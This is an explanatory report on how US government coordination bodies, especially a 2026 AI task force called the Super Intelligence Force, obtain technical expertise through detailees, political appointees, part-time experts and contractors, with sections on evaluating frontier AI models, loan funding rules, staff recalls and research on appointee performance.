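# How government bodies staff technical expertise for evaluating advanced technology: detailees, appointees and contractors

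## What a coordination body does and whom it can borrow

The Super Intelligence Force is a United States government task force on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026. His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The Force is a coordination body, meaning an office, council or task force that aligns the work of several agencies and usually has few staff of its own. Governments tend to set one up when a technology falls under many departments. The body collects what the agencies know, settles which of them does what, and advises a president or a cabinet. It seldom issues rules or licences.

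Advice about a complicated technology depends on the people who examined it, and a body with few staff has to find those people elsewhere. It can borrow civil servants, take in political appointees, consult outside experts and former officials, hire specialists for a few years, or pay contractors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has published little about the Force. Trump announced it in a social media post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reprints in full. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The post lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management,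 the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force's job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI, along with the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The post included no timeline and no indication of the group's powers, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

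The White House also released an account of the Force's first meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period. Counted from the meeting, that period ends on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, drawing on the same account, reported that they discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton told CNBC the next day that Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's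 AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

Everything else about the charter comes from the press, chiefly the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays the Journal's account that Ferguson, Michael and Kupor are vice chairs and that the members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The two outside participants are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the science council, and Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush. Sacks was Trump's first "AI czar" until his term as a part-time government employee ran out. The officials the Journal cited expect industry to remain the primary vehicle for managing risk. The president may extend the work past 120 days or hand it to an agency.

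The reported scope is very wide for a four-month job. The final report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group would also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

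The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so Congress has given it no powers and no protection from abolition. It is unclear whether a formal order created it. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two executive orders of 29 September, one on the new vocabulary and one on a government website, and treats the Force as a separate announcement. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* suggests that the vocabulary order may also have called for a new body. Either way, the Force has to act through other bodies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing by AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

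All four leaders went to law school. Clayton first earned an engineering degree, the only technical degree in the biographies that Mint compiled. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped start the cybersecurity practice, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 and later was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Ferguson clerked at the Supreme Court, advised Senator Mitch McConnell and was solicitor general of Virginia. Michael was chief business officer of the ride-hailing company Uber from 2013 to 2017. Kupor held senior posts at a web hosting company and then helped build Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms. Michael and Kupor have worked at technology companies, but on Mint's account none of the four worked as an engineer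 or a researcher before joining the government.

The chair of a coordination body spends much of the time getting agencies to agree, and Clayton, a former regulator and prosecutor, has practice at it. He has had mostly positive reviews in Washington so far, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). He also has less and less time. In late November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing Axios, reported in *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) that he was also running the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms Trump's nominee.

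Other people will therefore do the technical work, and the accounts of the charter mention no staff for the Force itself. Its leaders can draw on specialists in their own departments. The Pentagon's AI office, for example, has reported to Michael since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Justice Department has set up a task force to liaise with Clayton's. As is typical of such groups, nearly everyone on it already worked for the department. Eight parts of the department, from the Antitrust Division to the FBI, each send a representative, and the group inherits the staff of an earlier AI task force.

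### What evaluating a technology consists of

An evaluation has five steps, and they call for different people. Technical depth matters far more in some steps than in others. It is the ability to design, run, check or find fault with a test, which is a different skill from understanding a briefing about one. Suppose a coordination body wanted to know whether a new frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) could help someone shut down part of an electricity grid.

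The first step is to frame the question. The coordination body must decide whether the concern is a bored amateur or a foreign intelligence service, and whether the baseline is an attacker with no help or one who already has a search engine and older AI models. It must also decide how much extra help would lead the government to do something different. Intelligence officers, grid regulators and lawyers can settle most of this, because they know who attacks utilities and what the government may legally do about it. A specialist should still take part, since it is easy to choose a question that no feasible test can answer.

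Next someone has to choose a test or build one. Ready-made sets of hacking puzzles take little work to use and let the evaluator compare models, but the answers may have leaked into the model's training data, and the puzzles don't include defenders watching the network. A working replica of a utility's control system is more realistic, but building one takes months of work by people who understand both industrial equipment and AI. This step needs the most technical depth, and mistakes in it are hard for an outsider to see later.

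The third step is to run the test. Scores depend heavily on which tools the model has, how long it may work, how many attempts it gets, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. A clumsy set-up produces a low score that reflects the tester's mistakes more than the model's ability. The evaluator also has to know that a few failures prove little. If a model fails in all 20 of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (the upper limit *p* solves (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05). Bringing that limit down to 1 per cent takes about 300 straight failures. Even 1 per cent may be too high, since an attacker who can try 100 times at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A briefing could accurately state that the model failed every time, and an official without statistical training could easily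 take that for reassurance.

Another source of evidence is the developer, the company that builds the system, which has normally tested it before any government does. In the voluntary accord that preceded the Force, six companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits and evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. Keeping those promises would produce many documents for officials to read. A competent reader asks which version of the model the company tested, whether that version is the one on sale, what the company tested and left out, and whether it set its pass mark before or after seeing the results. This takes as much technical depth as running a test, and perhaps more, since the reader works from a summary without access to the raw records.

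The last step is to turn the result into advice. Suppose the model completed six of ten stages of the simulated attack with its safeguards off. The government could ask the company to delay the release, warn the utilities, restrict who gets access, or do nothing. The choice depends on legal powers, cost, the views of allied governments and the president's politics, which career officials from the affected agencies usually know best. Technical staff are needed at this step mainly to check that the advice still matches the result, because people tend to drop caveats as they condense a finding from a report to a memo to a single sentence in a meeting.

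The Force's committees fit the first and last of these steps fairly well, because they deal with incident reports, infrastructure and law enforcement, and agency officials can staff them. For the three steps in between, the Force would have to look to the science council, the auditors the companies hire, or specialists elsewhere in government, such as those at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

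### Six ways in

People join a US coordination body, or work for one, by six main routes. The table gives the usual terms; each route has exceptions.

| Route | Who employs and pays | Usual length of stay | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailee: a career civil servant on loan from a home agency | The home agency, sometimes with repayment from the borrower | Some months to two years | The borrower can end the loan; only the home agency can end the job |
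| Political appointee: an official whom the president or the president's team chooses | The agency or White House office the person joins | Often about two years, and rarely past the end of the administration | The president or the head of the agency, in most posts without giving a reason |
| Special government employee: a part-time expert or adviser | The agency that engages the person; some serve unpaid | At most 130 days in any 365 | The agency that engaged the person, at any time |
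| Fixed-term specialist: a term hire, a fellow, or a university employee on exchange | The agency for a term hire; often the home institution for an exchange, with costs shared | One to four years | The agency; on an exchange, the home institution can also recall the person |
| Contractor, or staff of a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a privately run research organisation that the government sponsors | The company or centre, out of what the government pays it | The life of the contract, commonly up to five years and often renewed | The company or centre; the government can end the contract |
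| Permanent specialist: a career employee of the body or of an agency that serves it | The agency | Indefinite | The agency, usually only for cause, with notice and a right of appeal |

Federal hiring commonly takes several months, which would use up most of the Force's 120 days before a new permanent specialist could start. In practice, a short-lived task force has to rely on detailees, appointees already in office, part-time advisers, and contracts that agencies have already signed. These people may be gone when the next model comes out, and newcomers lack what an evaluator learns from seeing how several generations of a system fail.

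The last column is relevant to candour. An appointee whom the president can dismiss without a reason takes a risk by reporting a result the president will dislike. A contractor may worry about contract renewal. A detailee has a secure job to return to but may wonder how the home agency will take a finding that embarrasses it. Permanent specialists have the most protection but are the slowest to recruit. The strength of these pressures in practice probably depends as much on the person in charge as on the staffing route.

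### Where the knowledge sits

The people who know frontier AI best mostly work for its developers, which makes all six routes difficult. Few organisations outside a handful of companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so most people learn how these systems behave while working at those companies. The companies also hold the internal test results and the records of how they trained each model, and they pay far more than government does.

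Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's appointees to the science council include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Zuckerberg and Huang also signed the September accord, so the council that will write the Force's risk report, including its chapter on accountability, has two members whose companies are among those making the accord's promises. Clayton said on CNBC that Sacks, the co-chair, would lead the study.

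There is a reasonable case for including Huang and Zuckerberg, who can call on engineers with direct experience of these systems. A panel without such people might write a worse report. Clayton has pointed to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. But the Federal Reserve has its own examiners and economists who can analyse a bank's model and tell the bank that it is wrong. The comparison holds for AI only if the government has people who can do the same with a developer's safety test and who do not depend on the developer for their next job.

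## Career staff lent by other agencies

Career civil servants come closest to that kind of independence, since most of them expect their next job to be in government too. A coordination body can get them quickly through a detail, a loan during which the employee keeps their post and pay grade at the home agency. Jay Clayton already runs an office staffed this way, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Many of its staff are detailees from those agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*.

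### From request to return

A loan usually begins when the borrowing body describes the skills it wants or asks for a particular person whom someone on its staff has worked with. The home agency then decides whom it can spare. Agencies find it hard to turn down the White House, but they can often offer someone other than the person requested. A borrowing body with no specialists of its own may have trouble telling whether the person offered has designed tests or only written policy about them.

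The two agencies then put the terms in writing. *Detail of Employees* (2022), an order of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much government purchasing, lists a memorandum of understanding and a Treasury form as the usual paperwork for a loan to another agency. The memorandum covers the place of work, the length of the loan, who supervises the employee, who pays for salary, benefits and travel, and how the agencies will handle training, equipment, timekeeping and performance appraisal. GSA allows loans of more than 120 days and lets an employee fill a job at a different grade, so a mid-ranking engineer can temporarily fill a more senior job.

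Work on national security or unreleased AI models often requires a security clearance. Agencies generally accept one another's background investigations, so a detailee who already holds a clearance can usually start much sooner than a newcomer, who may wait for months. White House offices add their own checks, which slow the process somewhat.

During the loan, the borrowing agency directs the detailee's daily work. The home agency usually still signs the annual appraisal, with comments from the borrowing agency, so the manager who decides on the detailee's promotion may have seen none of that year's work.

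Under the federal rules in eCFR's *§ 317.903 Details*, senior executives, the top rank of the career service, are expected to return to their official posts after a detail. While away, an executive "continues to encumber" the post, which means that the home agency cannot permanently give it to anyone else. The home agency goes without the executive's work and, unless the borrowing agency reimburses it, still pays the salary. Details to another job within the same agency are made in periods of at most 120 days. A senior executive may spend no more than 240 days on "unclassified duties", meaning work that has not been assigned a grade.

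In 2022 Congress created a special form of detail for cybersecurity staff, with more protection for the lending agency. According to the text on GovInfo, a detail must last at least 180 days and no more than a year, though the borrower can extend it by 60 days unless the home agency objects. The employee must agree to work for the home agency afterwards for as long as the detail lasted, which reduces the risk that the borrower will hire away scarce technical staff. Congress also told its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to assess whether participants returned with better skills and whether the rotations improved coordination between agencies. The programme expires on 21 June 2027 unless Congress renews it.

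### Who pays for the loan

Under 5 U.S.C. 3341, the head of a department can move employees among its own bureaus by written order for up to 120 days, and can renew the order for up to 120 days each time. The statute sets no limit on the number of renewals. It does not allow moving employees whom another law confines to one specific job.

Lending staff between agencies raises a budget problem. The Economy Act (31 U.S.C. 1535) lets one agency buy work from another at cost, so an agency that borrows a detailee under the act reimburses the lender. Many borrowers would rather not pay, but in 1985 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, ruled that an agency generally may not lend its staff for free. Congress gives each agency money for stated purposes. An agency that pays someone to do another agency's work spends that money on something Congress did not choose, and in effect gives the borrower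 a bigger budget than Congress approved.

The ruling still allowed agencies to lend staff for free if the work is close to what the lender normally does and helps it carry out its own job, or if the cost to the lender is negligible. The first exception covers a lot of coordination work. The Commerce Department could argue that lending an AI tester to a government-wide risk study advances its own testing, but the argument would be weaker if the tester spent the year arranging meetings.

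Congress can also authorise free loans of staff by statute, as it has for part of the White House. Under 3 U.S.C. 112, reproduced in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), any agency may lend employees to the White House Office, the Office of Administration, the vice president's office, the domestic policy staff and the staff of the Executive Residence. The borrowing office must repay an employee's salary only for time beyond 180 days in a fiscal year, and only if the employee does work that the office's own staff have done or would otherwise do.

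The amount the White House must repay depends on when the loan starts. Suppose the Energy Department lends the White House Office an engineer for a year from 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year. The department bears the cost for the first 180 days, until about the end of March, and the White House repays the salary for the other six months. If the engineer arrives on 1 April instead, the 180 days run out in the last days of September. The count then appears to restart on 1 October, because the statute applies the limit to each fiscal year, so the White House would owe only a few days' pay for the whole twelve months. The Super Intelligence Force has a 120-day charter, so if agencies lent people to it through the White House Office, the White House would owe nothing unless the president extended the work.

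The National Security Council (NSC), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director are not on the list, though they are among the offices that do the most coordinating on technology. All three belong to the Executive Office of the President, but they have to borrow staff under other authority, such as the Economy Act or the 1985 exceptions.

### How far White House offices rely on borrowed staff

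The National Security Council is the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, and its staff arrange the meetings at which departments debate their positions. Senior staff tend to be political appointees, and most junior staff are career officials on loan, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The mix changes with each president, according to *Background on the National Security Council and the President's recent moves* (2017), from the office of Senator Ron Johnson.

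An office can grow easily when borrowed staff cost it little. The NSC staff grew from 40 in 1991 to nearly 400 in 2016, according to *Limiting Size of NSC Staff*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It adds that two former defence secretaries, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, had complained about White House staff intruding into operational detail. The Congressional Research Service's *"Right-Sizing" the National Security Council Staff?*, written for members of Congress during the debate that followed, reports the criticism that the staff micromanaged departments, "often by relatively junior personnel". These complaints came from people on the receiving end, and nobody measured the effect. They are still a warning to any coordination body, because an official lent from the middle of an agency can end up using the White House's authority to instruct far more senior people, without much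 experience.

The House of Representatives proposed capping the National Security Council's professional staff at 100, including detailees. If a president exceeded the cap, the national security adviser would have needed Senate confirmation. Congress settled on 200 in the defence authorisation act for 2017. That cap is still in 50 U.S.C. 3021, as reproduced in vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 3021 National Security Council*, and it counts both detailees and the council's own employees. It excludes support staff, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of nearly 400.

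The ceiling makes it harder for the NSC to bring in technical specialists. Before, an NSC director who wanted an engineer for a year could ask for one. Now the engineer takes one of 200 places, so the director has to give up somebody who covers, say, the Middle East or nuclear weapons. A generalist who can follow a technical briefing may look like the better use of the place, since a generalist can also do other work.

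OSTP advises the president on science, and the cyber director's office coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Both borrow staff from other agencies, and OSTP has also taken in university scientists on temporary exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The two offices' work is more technical than most of the NSC's, so a scientist from an agency laboratory is more obviously useful there.

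Reliable counts of detailees are scarce, partly because Congress no longer requires every agency to report each year on everyone it has lent, with the person's grade, position and office. That requirement ended in May 2000, according to the notes to the code on GovInfo. The White House now has to report only how many people agencies have lent for more than 30 days under the five-office provision, and how much it repaid, according to the text of 3 U.S.C. 113 at Justia. That provision does not cover the NSC, OSTP or the cyber director. Figures for those offices mostly reach the public through the press, often when an administration sends detailees back to their agencies.

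### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, shortly after Trump took office for his second term, the White House sidelined about 160 National Security Council detailees while it reviewed staffing priorities, according to TRT World's *White House said to be revamping National Security Council under Rubio's lead*, which relays reporting by the Associated Press and CNN. If all 160 had been professional staff, they would have filled four-fifths of the places under the council's ceiling on such staff. Some may have done support work, so the share was perhaps lower. The council could hardly have done its normal work without them.

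A second round followed in May, after Trump removed Mike Waltz as national security adviser and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, took over on an interim basis. One Friday the White House put more than 100 NSC officials on administrative leave. It sent career detailees back to their agencies and returned or dismissed political appointees. A White House official confirmed the restructuring to the Associated Press without giving details, and the numbers come from unnamed sources.

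ODNI went through something similar a year later. Bill Pulte, a housing finance official whom Trump made acting director in June 2026 with instructions to shrink the office, removed 51 people within days, before Clayton took over. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, report that 45 of them were career officials on joint duty, the intelligence agencies' name for a tour at another agency, and that Pulte sent them back to their home offices. Those 45 remained employed, while the other six lost their jobs. Lillis and colleagues call those six political appointees, but CBS News counted career staff among them.

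Detailees keep their jobs at their home agency when a loan ends. The borrower can end the loan without showing misconduct or poor work, and without the notice and appeal that a dismissal from the career service would involve. A new leader of a coordination body staffed mostly by detailees can therefore quickly send most of its staff back at little legal risk. The body then loses what those officials know about half-finished projects, and it may have nobody left who can explain to their successors why they chose one test over another.

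It is unclear how much technical work the recalls interrupted. The accounts don't break them down by subject, and most NSC staff work on regional and military questions. The number of people who left together makes a loss of institutional memory a reasonable inference, but the reports don't describe a project that failed because of it.

Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that ODNI had outgrown its mandate and that many of its detailees should return to their home agencies. His argument has merit for technical staff, because a specialist who goes home is still in government and may do more testing there than at an office that mostly holds meetings. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, replied that ODNI had already shrunk greatly in 2025, when Trump's previous director planned to cut it from about 2,000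 people to 1,300. They warned that further large cuts would endanger its mission. Congress created the office because intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and employing people who have worked in several agencies is one of the few practical ways to address that failure.

### What borrowed staff can do for an evaluation

Detailees appeal to a task force that will last only a few months mainly because they can start quickly, but they also know how their agencies work. If the task force is studying whether an AI model might help someone attack a power grid, an official on loan from the Energy Department would know which utilities use the equipment in question, who at the department has tested it, and which warnings utilities tend to ignore. That knowledge helps most in framing the question and in turning the result into advice.

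A detailee's technical depth depends on the lending agency. An agency that attacks and defends networks can lend someone who has done that work. Coordination bodies rarely have laboratories, so the detailee can do little testing there. But someone who has built tests can find the gaps in a developer's safety report and keep its caveats in the advice that reaches the president. One such person may improve a coordination body's judgement more than several people who have only read about testing.

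If an agency has a team of ten who can test frontier models and lends one to the White House, the team loses a tenth of its capacity, and the agency can't permanently fill the post. It therefore has a reason to lend someone it will miss less, which is the most common complaint about details. The incentive is real, but the complaint rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A fair test would compare the appraisals of detailees with those of colleagues who stayed, but agencies seldom publish appraisals.

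Borrowing agencies can weaken a lender's incentive to keep its best staff. The intelligence agencies generally require a joint duty tour for promotion to their senior ranks, which gives ambitious officers a reason to go. The return-service rule for cybersecurity staff assures the lender that its specialist will come back. A coordination body can also request specific people if it knows the field well enough to identify them.

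Divided loyalty is harder to assess. Suppose the Force asked an official on loan from the Commerce Department whether Commerce's testing centre had missed a danger. The official would know better than almost anyone where to look, but would return within a year to work for the people under criticism, one of whom might write the official's appraisal. Even without instruction, a detailee can shade a finding by leaving out the most awkward part. But the same ties let the detailee telephone a former colleague and get an honest answer that the department would never put in a formal reply. A body that insists on people with no ties gives up some of that access.

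Short stays are most disruptive when they end in the middle of an evaluation. A specialist who comes for a year needs perhaps two months to learn the office and spends the last weeks preparing to leave. Building a good replica of an industrial control system can take most of the time in between. The next specialist then has to start again from the files. A coordination body can reduce the problem by having the old and new detailees overlap for a month, but if its staff numbers are capped, each overlap uses an extra position.

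### A unit that stays in its own agency

Some departments lend nobody and instead set up their own team to deal with the coordination body, as the Justice Department did for the Super Intelligence Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche established the department's task force in a memorandum dated 13 October 2026 and made public on 5 November. The memorandum makes the task force the department's "principal point of contact" with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's five other duties include organising the department's criminal and civil cases that involve AI, sorting out overlapping investigations, recommending enforcement priorities, and advising on legislation.

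A detailee from the Justice Department would work full time on Clayton's questions, while the task force works mainly on Blanche's. Its representatives stay under the department's supervision and keep their access to its files and investigators, and the White House cannot remove them. The Force gets an answer when it asks, but it can't reassign anyone to a problem that doesn't interest the department. If Blanche needs more people, he can move them from other parts of the department under the 120-day rule, without an interagency agreement.

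The arrangement also gives the department control over what the Force learns. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum states that the process should not slow cases down and lets prosecutors skip notification in an emergency. National Law Review's contributors still expect some delay. A single team that hears of every such case could warn the Force early of a pattern, such as several firms hiding the same kind of security breach. However, secrecy rules limit what prosecutors can share, and the department would decide whether to pass on the rest. A detailee at the Force might notice that a question needed asking, but would probably have no more right to see the case file than the Force's other staff.

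Continuity looks better so far than at the NSC. The unit inherited the staff of a task force that Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, announced in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, in consultation with David Sacks, as CBS News reported at the time. Bondi's group lasted nine months under that name, but its open cases moved to the new unit along with its people. An attorney general can redirect such a unit as quickly as a president can recall detailees, but the people usually remain in the same building, and a successor can ask them what they did.

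The Justice Department task force's members and duties bring little technical depth. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists only legal offices as members, apart from the FBI. This limited expertise will matter when the task force writes its guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair, has said the department plans to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave. Lawyers can check that a safeguard is documented and signed off, but testing whether it works means trying to get past it, and the task force would have to find someone in the FBI or another agency to do that. The most obvious candidate is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, with which the White House has tried a looser arrangement, asking CAISSI officials to report informally to a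 White House office while they stay in their jobs.

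## Political appointees in charge of technical work

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 12 October 2026 that three CAISI officials would answer to two political appointees at the White House, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The American government relies on political appointees far more than most governments do. A US president can make more than 4,000 appointments, while leaders of most other countries make between a few dozen and a few hundred, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. The Partnership is a non-profit group that argues for fewer appointees.

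### Kinds of appointment

The most senior appointees, including cabinet secretaries, agency heads, ambassadors and federal prosecutors, need Senate confirmation. There are roughly 1,200 of them, according to the website PolicyRisk. Candidates go through an FBI background check, a financial disclosure, a committee hearing and a vote. PolicyRisk estimates that this process took about 90 days on average under Ronald Reagan and has taken more than 250 under recent presidents. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence in 2026 (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026), but he needed no further vote to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

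Presidents also place political managers in the Senior Executive Service, whose members are mostly career officials. Under 5 U.S.C. 3134, appointees may hold at most 10 per cent of the service's positions across government, and at most 25 per cent in any one agency. In January 2026 the service had 770 appointees and 5,837 career executives, according to the Partnership for Public Service, so appointees held 11.7 per cent of the filled posts. That is apparently lawful, because the 10 per cent limit counts vacant positions as well as filled ones. The number of appointees had hardly changed since Joe Biden's presidency, when it peaked at 774, but the number of career executives had fallen from 8,127 when he left office. Without that fall, the 770 appointees would have held 8.7 per cent of the filled posts.

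Schedule C covers confidential and policy jobs, from junior assistants to chiefs of staff. The Office of Personnel Management approves each position, but no law limits how many there can be. In January 2026, 1,835 people held Schedule C jobs, more than at any time in the previous 40 years. By 31 July, Schedule C appointees and political senior executives together numbered 2,928, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*. The previous record was 2,531, under Bill Clinton.

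Trump created another category, Schedule G, by executive order in July 2025. The order (*Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service*, Federal Register, 2025) covers jobs of a "policy-making or policy-advocating character" whose holders normally leave when the presidency changes hands. Schedule C covers jobs of a "confidential or policy-determining character", and the administration argued that the difference in wording left a gap. Nick Bednar, a law professor, called the new schedule redundant because he thought most such jobs would fit under Schedule C, according to Ballotpedia News' *Trump executive order creates new federal employee classification for political appointees* (2025). The order names only the Department of Veterans Affairs, but OPM's *Guidance on Executive Order Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* (2025) opened the schedule to every agency that can hire outside the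 normal competitive process. Schedule G has no cap either, and the total of 2,928 does not include it.

The president fills White House jobs directly. PolicyRisk counts about 400 presidential appointments that need no Senate vote, including the chief of staff and the national security adviser. According to the Partnership, about two-thirds of these posts are on commissions, councils and boards, and the rest are in the Executive Office of the President. Under 3 U.S.C. 105, the president can hire White House Office staff without following the ordinary federal employment rules, so new staff can start quickly.

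### Career staff with weaker protection

Schedule Policy/Career covers career employees in jobs that influence policy. They do not expect to leave with the president, but the civil service rules on dismissal do not protect them. Trump ordered the schedule on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. OPM issued the final regulations in February 2026, and they are available on GovInfo.

Trump then signed the order applying the schedule in early June, according to Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*. Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* that agencies had one week to reclassify about 8,000 employees. The Partnership had expected the schedule to cover tens of thousands, and a president could still add more.

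In October Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected a broader argument for dismissing career staff. The administration had claimed that the Civil Service Reform Act, the 1978 law behind most federal job protections, usurps the president's power under Article II of the Constitution. Furman wrote that accepting this claim would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. The decision helps career staff who still have ordinary protections, but it did not concern Schedule Policy/Career and so left the June order unchanged.

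Someone who only runs tests on AI models probably does not have a policy job, but the head of a testing team who also drafts recommendations might. That person often decides which caveats go into the memo to a minister or president, so weaker job protection could affect the advice even if it never affected a test. It is unclear how many of the 8,000 supervise technical work.

### What an appointee adds, and what the job does not require

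Test results have no effect until someone with authority acts on them, and career testers lack the authority to impose or lift export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on two new models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, because of concern about their hacking capabilities, and Anthropic took the models down. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the people around that decision. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not oversee AI testing. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, listened to Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial sector and helped reopen communication with the company. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks.

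Appointees can also order agencies to do things that a career official could only request. A cabinet secretary can order two bureaus to share their files, decide which laboratory tests a model first, or move money to pay for the work. The secretary also knows what the president is willing to do, which saves staff from developing options the president would reject.

Access to senior officials can also create confusion. According to Axios, Bessent and Cairncross clashed over who should lead the response to Anthropic. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A finding from the testing centre might have led to a different result depending on which man received it.

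The law requires little technical knowledge of these appointees. Under 50 U.S.C. 3023, the director of national intelligence must have "extensive national security expertise", which need not include knowledge of computing. White House staff need no particular qualification. The Schedule G order directed the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to consider whether candidates would be "suitable exponents of the President's policies" and to ignore their party affiliation, but it did not mention expertise. Senators can expose a nominee who knows nothing about the job at a hearing, but they weigh many other things when they vote.

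Some political appointees do have technical expertise. Arvind Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he became director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute, on 30 June 2026. But David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who ran AI policy at the start of Trump's second term, were experts in technology investment rather than in evaluating AI models (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

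### Research on appointees and performance

The best-known American study of how well appointees run programmes is *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), by the political scientist David Lewis. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced merit hiring for federal jobs. Lewis used scores that the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave to several hundred programmes under George W. Bush. OMB's examiners worked through a standard questionnaire with each agency on the programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Each programme received a score out of 100, with results counting for half.

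Lewis then compared programmes in bureaus run by appointees with programmes in bureaus run by career officials. After he adjusted for other differences, the appointees' programmes scored roughly five points lower. The gap was modest, and many appointees would have outscored many career managers. Looking for the reason, Lewis found that appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, including management jobs outside government. Career managers had more experience in the bureau they ran and stayed in charge longer, and those two characteristics were associated with higher scores.

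One objection is that presidents do not assign appointees at random. They may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble or that they want to shrink, and such programmes might score badly under anyone. A researcher can adjust for a programme's size and type but not for everything a president knew when choosing who would run it.

Another possible problem is that OMB's examiners, who are mostly career civil servants, may have thought better of managers with backgrounds like their own. Career managers may also be better at filling in government questionnaires. But OMB worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so political pressure on the examiners would more likely have raised appointees' scores than lowered them. Selection seems the more serious problem. The scores also measured how well a programme was managed, which is different from whether its chief would understand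 a safety test.

Later work suggests that the reason for an appointment matters. In 2012 Nick Gallo and Lewis used the same kind of scores and found that programmes run by people who had worked for the president's campaign or party did worse than those run by other appointees or by career officials. The evidence against appointees chosen for their technical knowledge is therefore weaker than a simple comparison of all appointees with career staff implies.

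Other research finds benefits from political alignment. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), studied career officials who manage federal contracts. Cost overruns were about 8 per cent higher than average when an official's party did not hold the presidency. The same officials did better when their party did, so the difference can't be explained by one party having worse contract managers. The likely cause was morale. The study is not about appointees, but it supports the idea that people work harder for leaders whose aims they share. Guillermo Toral, who studied local government in Brazil, argued more directly that political ties can improve public services, because politicians can more easily monitor and reward people they know.

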